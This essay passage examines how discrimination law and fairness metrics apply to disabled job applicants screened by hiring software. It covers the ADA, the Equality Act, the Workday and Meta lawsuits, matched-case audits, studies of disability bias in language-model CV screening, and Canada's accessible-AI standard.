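Powell had a point, because the four employees still relied on group figures, taken from the exam instead of the promotions. An auditor who applied *Teal* to Trewin's example would check the timed test separately but might find no disparity, because the other 45 disabled applicants could raise the group's average on that test too. The screen-out rule avoids this problem because a claim can rest on one person's result.

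### The EEOC's 2022 guidance and its withdrawal

In May 2022, the EEOC applied these rules to hiring software and warned employers about tools that vendors call "bias-free". The term typically means that a vendor has compared average results by race, sex and similar characteristics and adjusted the tool to reduce any gaps. Doing the same for disability would not prevent the tool from screening someone out, because "each disability is unique". The EEOC also noted that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule do not apply to disability.

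Several of the EEOC's examples involve software not designed to detect disability. A chatbot might reject everyone who mentions a long gap in employment, including people who stopped work for medical treatment. An employer might rate staff partly by keystrokes per minute, which would count against a blind employee who dictates. The EEOC therefore advised employers to tell people in advance what a tool measures. An employee who knows that keystrokes are counted can ask for a different measure.

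The EEOC took the guidance off its website in January 2025, in the first days of the second Trump administration, and does not appear to have replaced it. The guidance had no legal force, so removing it did not change employers' duties under the ADA and its regulations. The Department of Justice's similar guidance, meant mainly for state and local governments, was still online in July 2026.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The order names Title VII, the main law on race and sex discrimination at work, but not the ADA. That September the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told its staff to close disparate-impact complaints by the end of the month. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules on race, colour and national origin for organisations that receive federal money.

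Disabled people have lost less than other groups in one respect. An executive order can't repeal the screen-out rule, and an applicant can challenge an employer's refusal to accommodate them without claiming disparate impact. Applicants can also still sue if the EEOC closes their complaint, but few can investigate a tool and demand records as the agency could. It is unclear whether the EEOC would treat a screen-out complaint as a disparate-impact case and drop it.

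Some states have since become stricter. According to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*, new California regulations forbid automated decision systems that have a disparate impact on the basis of disability.

### British law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including disability, race and sex, but treats disability differently from the others. Binns and Kirkham argue that fairness research on disability therefore needs a different approach from research on race or gender.

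One difference is in indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. A claimant must show that a practice disadvantages their group, and it must also have disadvantaged them personally, as in the *Essop* case. For disability, the Act defines this group as people with the same disability. A tribunal would compare blind applicants with applicants who are not blind, so good results for wheelchair users could not hide a disadvantage to blind applicants. Binns and Kirkham note that a claimant may prove the disadvantage with statistics but doesn't have to, which makes such a narrow comparison workable.

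*Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017) resembles Trewin's example. Brookes, who has Asperger's syndrome, applied to train as a government lawyer. The first stage was an online multiple-choice test of judgement. Brookes asked to give short written answers instead, and the service refused. Brookes scored 12 when the pass mark was 14. The tribunal had no conclusive evidence of the reason, but it found that Brookes was a capable candidate and that difficulty with the multiple-choice format was a likely explanation. Testing judgement was a legitimate aim, but the service could have allowed written answers. Brookes won, and an appeal tribunal upheld the decision.

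Disabled people can also claim "discrimination arising from disability". An employer commits this if it treats someone unfavourably because of something that results from their disability and can't justify doing so. In 2008, the House of Lords decided in *Lewisham v Malcolm* that the earlier law required a comparison with a non-disabled person in the same circumstances. This made claims almost impossible to win, since an employer that dismissed a disabled person for long absence could reply that it would dismiss anyone absent for so long. In the 2010 Act, Parliament added the current claim, which requires no such comparison.

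A slow answer caused by a screen reader would fit this definition well. But an employer has a defence if it did not know about the disability and could not reasonably have known. This may protect an employer whose software never collects information about disability. The defence does not apply to indirect discrimination.

Treating disabled people more favourably than others is also lawful. Many British employers, for instance, guarantee interviews to disabled applicants who meet the minimum requirements. For most other characteristics, as Binns and Kirkham explain, an employer may take limited positive action but may not positively discriminate. American law has a similar asymmetry. Since 2008 the ADA has barred claims that someone was discriminated against for not being disabled, while another statute forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex. So an employer in either country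 could probably lower its cut-off for disabled applicants to achieve parity, but neither country's discrimination law requires parity.

The Act can also apply to vendors. Binns and Kirkham note that someone who induces another person to discriminate may be liable, and that this could include an expert who gives inaccurate information. A vendor that wrongly assured an employer that its test was accessible might be liable.

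### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American case about hiring software has not yet produced a finding on whether anyone suffered discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's tools rejected him more than 100 times, sometimes within hours. The speed suggests automatic screening, but the number of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. In Trewin's example, a fair system has about a 13% chance of rejecting someone 100 times in a row.

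In 2024, Judge Lin allowed disparate-impact claims based on race, age and disability to continue in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, but dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. Jill Hughes, one of three plaintiffs who joined later, alleges that Workday's software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or work patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, and screen people out because of them.

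Lin let this ADA claim go ahead in June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes it as a claim about "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Lin was deciding only whether the new allegations fell within the changes the court had already permitted. The court has not yet decided whether they are true.

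Workday denies the claims. It told reporters that its technology considers only job qualifications, not traits such as disability, and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. Ignoring protected traits doesn't fully answer Hughes, because a gap in employment is not a protected trait but could still be a proxy for one. The problem that the EEOC described applies to Workday's testing.

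The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's reply of 10 November. Workday argues that employers make the decisions and choose which features to switch on. It also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence for Workday, because most applications fail at both groups of employers and such accounts would not reveal a modest disadvantage. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

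The ADA's focus on the individual makes it harder to bring a claim on behalf of many people. In *Hohider v. United Parcel Service* (2009), an appeals court refused to let a large group of injured workers sue UPS together, largely because a court would have to decide separately whether each was able to do the job. Workday could make a similar argument about disabled applicants to thousands of different jobs.

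### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

On 13 July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company anonymously over its plan to cut about 8,000 jobs. They allege that Meta used AI tools to score and rank staff based on their keystrokes, browser history and AI use. They argue that employees cannot build up many of these scores while on medical leave or when a disability reduces their output. About half of the 26 had taken leave for pregnancy or to care for family (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*), so the case is only partly about disability.

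In a sworn statement described in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026), a Meta personnel director said that managers used neutral criteria such as past ratings, job level and skills, and that no AI chose anyone for layoff. If this is right, the plaintiffs' account of the tools is irrelevant, though past ratings could still reflect time on leave.

Judge William Orrick declined on 17 July to halt the layoffs. He found "serious questions" about the merits but did not find that the employees were likely to win, and noted that they "were not in the rooms where it happened". They had no evidence to counter Meta's statement. On 24 August, Orrick said that they were also unlikely to win a longer-lasting order (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). He did not decide on either date whether Meta had discriminated.

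### The limits of individual claims

The Meta case illustrates the main criticism of relying on individual claims, that they work only for people who know something went wrong and can afford to act on it. In a Reuters analysis, Wiessner (2026) reports that workers often know little about how their employers use AI. Many have signed agreements to take disputes to private arbitration. Each of the 26 will have to argue their own case there, in confidence, so evidence that one uncovers may never reach the others. Workday has no such agreements with job applicants, which is one reason its case is still in open court.

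Applicants are usually less able than employees to notice a problem. A blind applicant may know that the test was awkward, but not that the system scored the timing or that they would otherwise have come tenth. In the United States, they have 180 days to complain to the EEOC, or 300 in places with their own discrimination law, and must do so before suing under the ADA. In Britain, where Brookes received £860 in compensation, Binns and Kirkham argue that equality law often goes unenforced because individuals have to bring cases and risk the costs.

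Better notice would help. A New York City law requires employers to tell candidates at least ten business days before using certain hiring tools, and to say which characteristics the tools will assess. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found such notices from only 13. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, but an applicant has no easy way to tell.

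Group statistics don't depend on anyone complaining. An auditor who found that a vendor's test had rejected all 183 technology users who took it could report a problem that none of them had noticed. The figures could also help an individual in court, because they make it less likely that a single low score was a coincidence. They would also cover people who would have missed the shortlist anyway, who have little to gain from a lawsuit but were still entitled to a fair test.

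Figures by type of disability would be much more useful to a claimant than a single parity figure for all disabled applicants, but claimants can rarely get them. The single figure could even hurt a claimant's case if an employer used it to suggest that its system was fair.

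## Comparing similar individuals instead of groups

Individual fairness requires a system to treat two people alike if they are alike for the purposes of the decision, whichever groups they belong to. Much the same idea applies in discrimination law, where a disabled applicant can win a claim without showing how any group fared. Trewin thought individual fairness suited disability better than statistical parity does.

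### The formal condition

Dwork and colleagues write the condition as an inequality that must hold for every pair of people, x and y:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between the two people, from 0 if they are alike for the task to 1 if they have nothing relevant in common. M is the system, which gives each person a chance of selection instead of a yes or no. D is the gap between their chances. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of an interview, the other must have at least 50%.

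An ordinary shortlist breaks this rule. The applicants ranked 20th and 21st may be almost identical, but one is certain of an interview and the other has no chance. To satisfy the rule, the employer has to use a lottery near the cut-off. If neighbours in the ranking are 0.05 apart, the employer could interview the top ten for certain and give the next 20 people chances that fall in steps of five percentage points, from 97.5% to 2.5%. That still fills 20 places on average, but the 30th applicant could get an interview when the 11th does not, and few employers would want to explain that to the 11th.

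How D measures the gap also matters when selection is rare. If D is the plain difference between two applicants' chances, similar applicants at a distance of 0.05 can have chances of 2% and 0%. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a ratio may work better. At the same distance, if one applicant's chance were 2%, the other's would have to be between about 1.9% and 2.1%.

A system that gives everyone the same 2% chance always satisfies individual fairness, so meeting that condition doesn't ensure a good choice. Dwork and colleagues have the employer pick the system that best serves its purposes from those that meet the condition.

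Individual fairness guarantees parity only when the two groups have nearly the same distribution under the distance measure. It allows a lower selection rate for disabled applicants if they are less able to do a particular job, which answers Trewin's objection that parity makes no allowance for genuine differences.

### Thirty minutes and fifty-five

Trewin favors individual fairness mainly because an auditor can check it without knowing who is disabled. The auditor compares the outcomes of applicants with similar test scores and qualifications. This gets around both the ban on asking applicants about disability and their reluctance to disclose it.

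Suppose two people in Trewin's example give identical answers on the online test. One finishes in 30 minutes, and the other, who uses a screen reader, takes 55. Whether the system may treat them differently depends on which differences are included in the distance measure. In the table, each minute of difference adds 0.04 to the distance, up to the maximum of 1. The last row assumes that the test takes 1.8 times as long with a screen reader.

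| What the measure counts | Distance between the two | Largest gap allowed in their chances |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0 | None |
| Answers and minutes taken | 1 | 100 points |
| Answers and minutes, adjusted for the screen reader | About 0.02 | About 2 points |

With the first measure, the auditor would catch the fault from the test records alone, because two people with the same answers got very different scores. With the second, the system could guarantee one applicant an interview, reject the other, and still be "individually fair". Trewin warns about this and gives test-taking time as an example of an attribute that lets bias into the measure.

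The third measure handles speed best, so it looks like a sensible compromise for a job where speed matters. But the auditor has to know who used a screen reader, so the measure loses the advantage that drew Trewin to individual fairness. It also needs a fair figure for the extra time, and 1.8 would be too high for some people and too low for others.

Comparing applicants only by their answers can also be unfair. If three questions depend on a chart with no text description, the screen reader user will probably get them wrong. The two applicants then differ on the measure, so the system may treat them differently even though they know the same things.

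### Who chooses the measure

Dwork and colleagues called justifying the similarity measure one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They wanted the measure to be public and open to continual revision, and thought a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Their method works the same way whether or not the measure is right, so passing shows only that the system follows the measure it was given.

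*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) says the biggest barrier to using individual fairness is that each kind of decision needs its own measure of similarity. It proposes learning the measure from a qualified, fair-minded person, called an arbiter. The arbiter judges how different people are from a few representative individuals, and a program extends these judgments to people the arbiter has never seen. This saves a great deal of work, but an arbiter who has never watched anyone take a test with a screen reader could easily judge the 30-minute and 55-minute applicants to be very different, and the program would then apply that mistake to other applicants.

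People involved in hiring already tend to think this way. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that when they were asked what fairness meant, their answers overwhelmingly matched individual fairness. Many seemed unaware of any other issue as long as the candidates were qualified. The study leaves open what makes two job seekers similar, which is the point on which the two test-takers differ.

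### Matched-case testing

An auditor can avoid most of the argument about distance through matched-case testing, which means submitting the same application twice and changing only the sign of disability. The distance between the two versions is zero on any reasonable measure, so a consistent difference in the results is evidence against the system. Economists have long sent matched applications to human employers, as in the accounting experiment.

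Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, turns this into a check on each decision. The auditor takes a real applicant, resets the protected information to that of the favoured group, scores the application again and subtracts:

shift = original score − score after the reset

A negative shift means that the protected information lowered the score. If the reset also moves the applicant across the cut-off, that information changed the decision. Barach tested the method on race, sex and age, but not on disability. In a set of US census records, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked as most suspect found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when cases were chosen by group membership.

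In a narrow sense, the method needs no similarity measure, as Barach writes, but the auditor must first sort every piece of information into "merit", which stays fixed, and "protected", which changes. If the auditor counts response time as merit, both versions of the screen reader user's application will include the 55 minutes and the shift will be zero. This is the same case as the second row of the table. Barach acknowledges that the method misses any unlisted stand-in for a protected trait.

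Matched cases largely solve the sample-size problem, because the auditor writes the applications instead of waiting for real ones. Each case is also more informative, because two versions of one application differ in a single respect, whereas real applicants differ in many ways that average out only in large samples. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that standard fairness software loses this advantage by treating the two versions as unrelated people.

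Comparing pairs takes far less data than comparing groups. Only pairs with different results count as evidence, and if the disability sign made no difference, either version would be equally likely to win in each of those pairs. If there are five such pairs and the disability version loses in all of them, chance alone would produce that result only about 3% of the time. An auditor waiting for real technology users would need 149 of them to detect total exclusion. The five pairs should come from different applications, though, or the auditor will have learned about only one CV.

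### GPT-4 in 2024

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) reports the first well-known experiment of this kind on a chatbot. The researchers tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, using the real CV of one of their team, a disabled graduate student in computer science. The student had already passed a recruiter's first screening for the job in the experiment, a student research post at a large software company.

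The control CV left out four items related to disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a discussion panel and membership of a student association. The researchers made six versions that included these items, one for disability in general and five for particular disabilities, and asked GPT-4 ten times to rank each against the control. They then repeated the test with a customised GPT-4 that they had instructed to avoid bias against disabled people and to follow the principles of disability justice.

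| Disability named in the CV | Ranked first by GPT-4, out of 10 | Ranked first by the customised version, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blind | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deaf | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total, out of 60 | 15 | 37 |

The disability version had everything in the control CV plus four achievements. Glazko and colleagues argue that it should therefore have ranked first every time, but GPT-4 ranked it first in a quarter of the trials. They also tested extra awards unrelated to disability, and GPT-4 did not mark those down.

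The model's written explanations suggest how the penalty arose. According to them, the autism version showed less leadership experience than the control, although it listed an extra leadership award. They described the research in the cerebral palsy version as narrow, although it was the same as in the control.

The two versions of the CV differed in content as well as in the sign of disability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disability. The test covered one CV and one job, with ten trials for each disability. A model that picked at random would choose the disability version two times or fewer out of ten about 5% of the time, so the figures for depression and cerebral palsy are suggestive at best. The result for autism is much harder to attribute to chance. When Glazko and colleagues gave GPT-4 two identical CVs, it still ranked one above the other in three trials out of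 ten.

An auditor who reported only that the disability version won 25% of the time would miss that blind candidates did as well as the control and that autistic candidates never won.

### Newer models in 2025 and 2026

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, came closer to isolating the effect of disability. They gave five language models three candidates with the same name, race, gender and qualifications, and asked each model to choose one. The candidates differed only in their answer to the disability question that many American employers put on their forms: yes, no, or "I do not want to answer". The study covered 16 occupations in which disabled and non-disabled people have similar employment rates.

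Over about 102,000 trials, all five models in every occupation chose candidates who said they had no disability more often than those who said they had one or declined to answer. Two models preferred candidates who declined to answer over those who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. One model's explanation was that the candidate without a disability had "built a career without needing accommodations".

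This finding is strong evidence of the direction of the bias but weak evidence of its size, because when three candidates are otherwise identical, even a slight preference can decide the choice every time. Employers also normally withhold these forms from whoever makes the decision, so the finding is mainly a reason to withhold them from the software too.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* gives a better idea of the size of the bias, because its candidates also differed in education, skills and experience. The 6% penalty for disability came from 20 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which each made 70,800 choices between pairs of résumés. The drop from Glazko's results to 6% is not evidence of progress, because the two figures measure different things. A bias that decides nearly every choice between nearly identical candidates will decide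 far fewer between candidates who differ in other ways.

The same study traces the penalty partly to the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms. In ten pairs of models from before and after this training, the penalty was about two and a half times as large afterwards. The study then examined the safety part of the training data for Olmo 3, whose training data are public. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This difference is a plausible explanation, but the evidence comes from one family of models. The study also treated all disabled candidates as one group.

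*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) covers disabilities separately. The researchers had six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about candidates for a teaching or software job. Some candidates were blind, some were autistic and some had cerebral palsy, and some profiles also gave gender, nationality or caste. The researchers checked the conversations for eight kinds of harmful language, such as doubting a candidate's independence or valuing them only as a sign of diversity.

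At least one of the study's categories appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, and common tools for detecting toxic text flagged none of it. The 99.7% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the prompt listed disability among the candidate's main characteristics, which made the models more likely to discuss it, and because the categories are broad enough to include a remark that someone can be as productive as anyone else with the right tools. The comparison between disabilities is more informative. The models more often credited autistic candidates with extraordinary abilities, which is a different distortion from the missing leadership experience in the GPT-4 test. The study examined how models write about candidates and did not test whom they would hire.

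Differences in how one model handles various disabilities don't reliably carry over to another. *AccessEval* (2025), which is not about hiring, scored the factual accuracy of models' answers to questions related to nine types of disability. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores varied by only 0.06 between types. The scores of the smallest model in the InternLM family varied by 0.35, and the types ranked in a different order. An employer therefore has to test the model it uses.

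Not every matched test finds a problem. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tried their method on 100 invented candidates and five jobs, with disability as one of five characteristics. The software ranked candidates by how closely their résumés matched the job description. Changes in score and in who made the shortlist stayed within the researchers' limits for every characteristic. This was a demonstration, not an audit of a product in use. Still, it's plausible that software which only compares texts reacts less to a mention of disability than a chatbot asked for its judgment.

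Matched cases also need careful construction. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested gender and race with 2,484 résumés and found that models estimated higher salaries for the male versions. Where name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from adjectives and phrases that the researchers had added to make each version realistic. Similarly, if a résumé signals disability through membership of a deaf students' association, a test would need to separate the model's reaction to the word "deaf" from its reaction to an unfamiliar association. Keita and colleagues also found that models recognised the signals for some groups nearly every time and for others less than half the time, so a test may find no bias only because the model missed the signal.

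### What a matched application leaves out

An invented applicant never has to use the website, because the auditor feeds a finished application into the software. The test therefore starts after many disabled people have already dropped out. The job seekers interviewed by Imteyaz and colleagues depended on forms that don't time out, security checks that don't block a screen reader, and software that reads their résumés correctly. The same paper cites a finding that 97% of home pages break the main international guidelines for web accessibility.

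In Trewin's example, an auditor could submit the same answers twice, with times of 30 and 55 minutes, and the score would be lower for the longer time. But someone has to think of varying the time, and the obvious way to learn that time matters is to watch a screen reader user take the test.

Matching also removes differences that disability itself causes. Glazko and colleagues note that many disabled job seekers have gaps in their qualifications because of wider inequities. If both versions of an application have an unbroken work history, the test cannot detect a rule that rejects people with gaps. The auditor can test gaps separately, but that test no longer varies only the word "disabled", so the auditor must again decide which differences ought to count.

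Identical treatment may also be the wrong goal, since the law may entitle one of the two applicants to extra time.

### Canada's standard for accessible AI

Canada has taken a different approach, which doesn't rely on any single measure of fairness. *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2), published in December 2025 by the federal body Accessibility Standards Canada, sets out what an organisation should do when its AI systems affect disabled people. People with disabilities make up at least 30% of the committees that write the body's standards. CAN-ASC-6.2 is voluntary unless another rule requires an organisation to follow it.

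The standard requires organisations to report how well their systems perform for people with disabilities separately from the overall results. It doesn't clearly require a breakdown by type of disability, so a vendor could perhaps comply by reporting one figure for all disabled people, which would have the same weakness as an aggregate test.

The standard uses "statistical discrimination" to mean the harm that statistical reasoning does to people who are far from the average, whereas economists use the term for judging people by their group's average. According to the standard, proportional data cannot fix this harm. Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 past applicants, five of whom used assistive technology, exactly their share of the population. The data are representative, but the model has only five examples of people taking the test with assistive technology and 995 of people taking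 it without.

Because disabled people will probably remain outliers, the standard forbids organisations to subject them to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and access to an equivalent alternative, meaning one that is as available, timely, cheap and convenient. They must be able to ask that someone who understands the needs of disabled people either decide the case themselves or supervise the system and make the final decision. For example, a blind student whose exam is monitored by a camera that may track eye movements must be free to ask for a human monitor without penalty.

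Anyone the decision affects, including clients and employees, can use the option, so using it doesn't reveal a disability. In Trewin's example, the five technology users could have their tests read by somebody who knew why their answers were slow. This would help even if nobody had found the fault in the scoring.

Human decisions aren't necessarily fairer. In matched tests, human employers have penalised disabled applicants much more heavily than language models have, which is presumably why the standard calls for an expert and not just any person. Employers also need a way to compare the software's judgments with the specialist's, because if software ranks 995 applicants and a specialist assesses five, all 1,000 still have to be put in one order. The standard leaves organisations to work out how.

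The standard also addresses the shortage of data. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm, organisations may not use a lack of measurable certainty as a reason to delay protection. An employer with good reason to think that its timing rule shuts people out could not wait for 149 technology users to apply and fail. One missed interview may not seem serious, but the standard also tells organisations to count harm that builds up over many small decisions, as when a blind applicant meets the same vendor's test at 50 employers.

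Other provisions, few of which depend on statistics, require organisations to pay disabled people to test a system before it is used, to keep a public register of harms, and to stop using a system that no longer meets the criteria.

### The disability-justice criticism

Some critics think that better measures will never be enough. Many draw on disability justice, an approach that disabled activists of colour developed in the 2000s, which treats disability together with race, class and gender and wants the people most affected to lead. Their argument about hiring software runs roughly as follows:

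1. Disabilities differ in kind and degree, and the same person's disability changes with time and setting.
2. Any fairness measure has to put people into fixed categories or describe them with a fixed set of facts, so it loses much of this variation.
3. What is left tends to present the disability as a fault in the person, because the measure includes the applicant and leaves out the website, the job description and the office.
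4. Correcting the numbers therefore leaves those barriers, and the people who decide on them, where they were.

The critics accept that fairness methods can reduce some disparities, but conclude that disabled people also need access to the process and a say in how it works. Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process*, similarly hold that disability needs a fundamentally different approach from other protected characteristics. Phutane and colleagues quote a 2019 argument that research on AI bias can't simply add disability as a separate category, since forms of disadvantage interlock. Their results give this some support, because harms such as tokenism rose by 10% to 51% when a disabled candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste.

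The criticism applies to individual fairness as much as to parity. Somebody has to decide whether 25 extra minutes make two applicants different, and that decision settles the outcome before testing begins. If the employer or vendor decides alone, the test will probably reflect how non-disabled people work. Publishing the measure, as Dwork and colleagues proposed, would let others object, but it would not oblige anyone to consider their objections. The Canadian standard goes further by requiring organisations to involve disabled people in planning, buying and overseeing the system.

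Defenders of measurement can reply that someone has to find a harm before anyone can use their power to stop it. A person reading a single GPT-4 ranking would not have known that the autism version of a CV lost ten times out of ten, because each explanation sounded reasonable by itself. Measurement also shows whether a remedy works. Glazko and colleagues based their customised version of GPT-4 on the principles of disability justice. It did much better for deaf candidates but no better for candidates with depression. Without measuring the results, the researchers might have assumed that it helped everyone.

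This reply is convincing as far as it goes, and it doesn't contradict the criticism, which concerns what measures can't do. The disagreement is over whether a good result reduces the pressure on employers. The audit method of Yashwant and colleagues ends by grading each result as pass, investigate or fail, and an employer with many passes has less reason to listen to a blind applicant who couldn't get past the login screen. This is a strong argument for putting disabled people in charge of what gets tested, but it does little to justify not testing.
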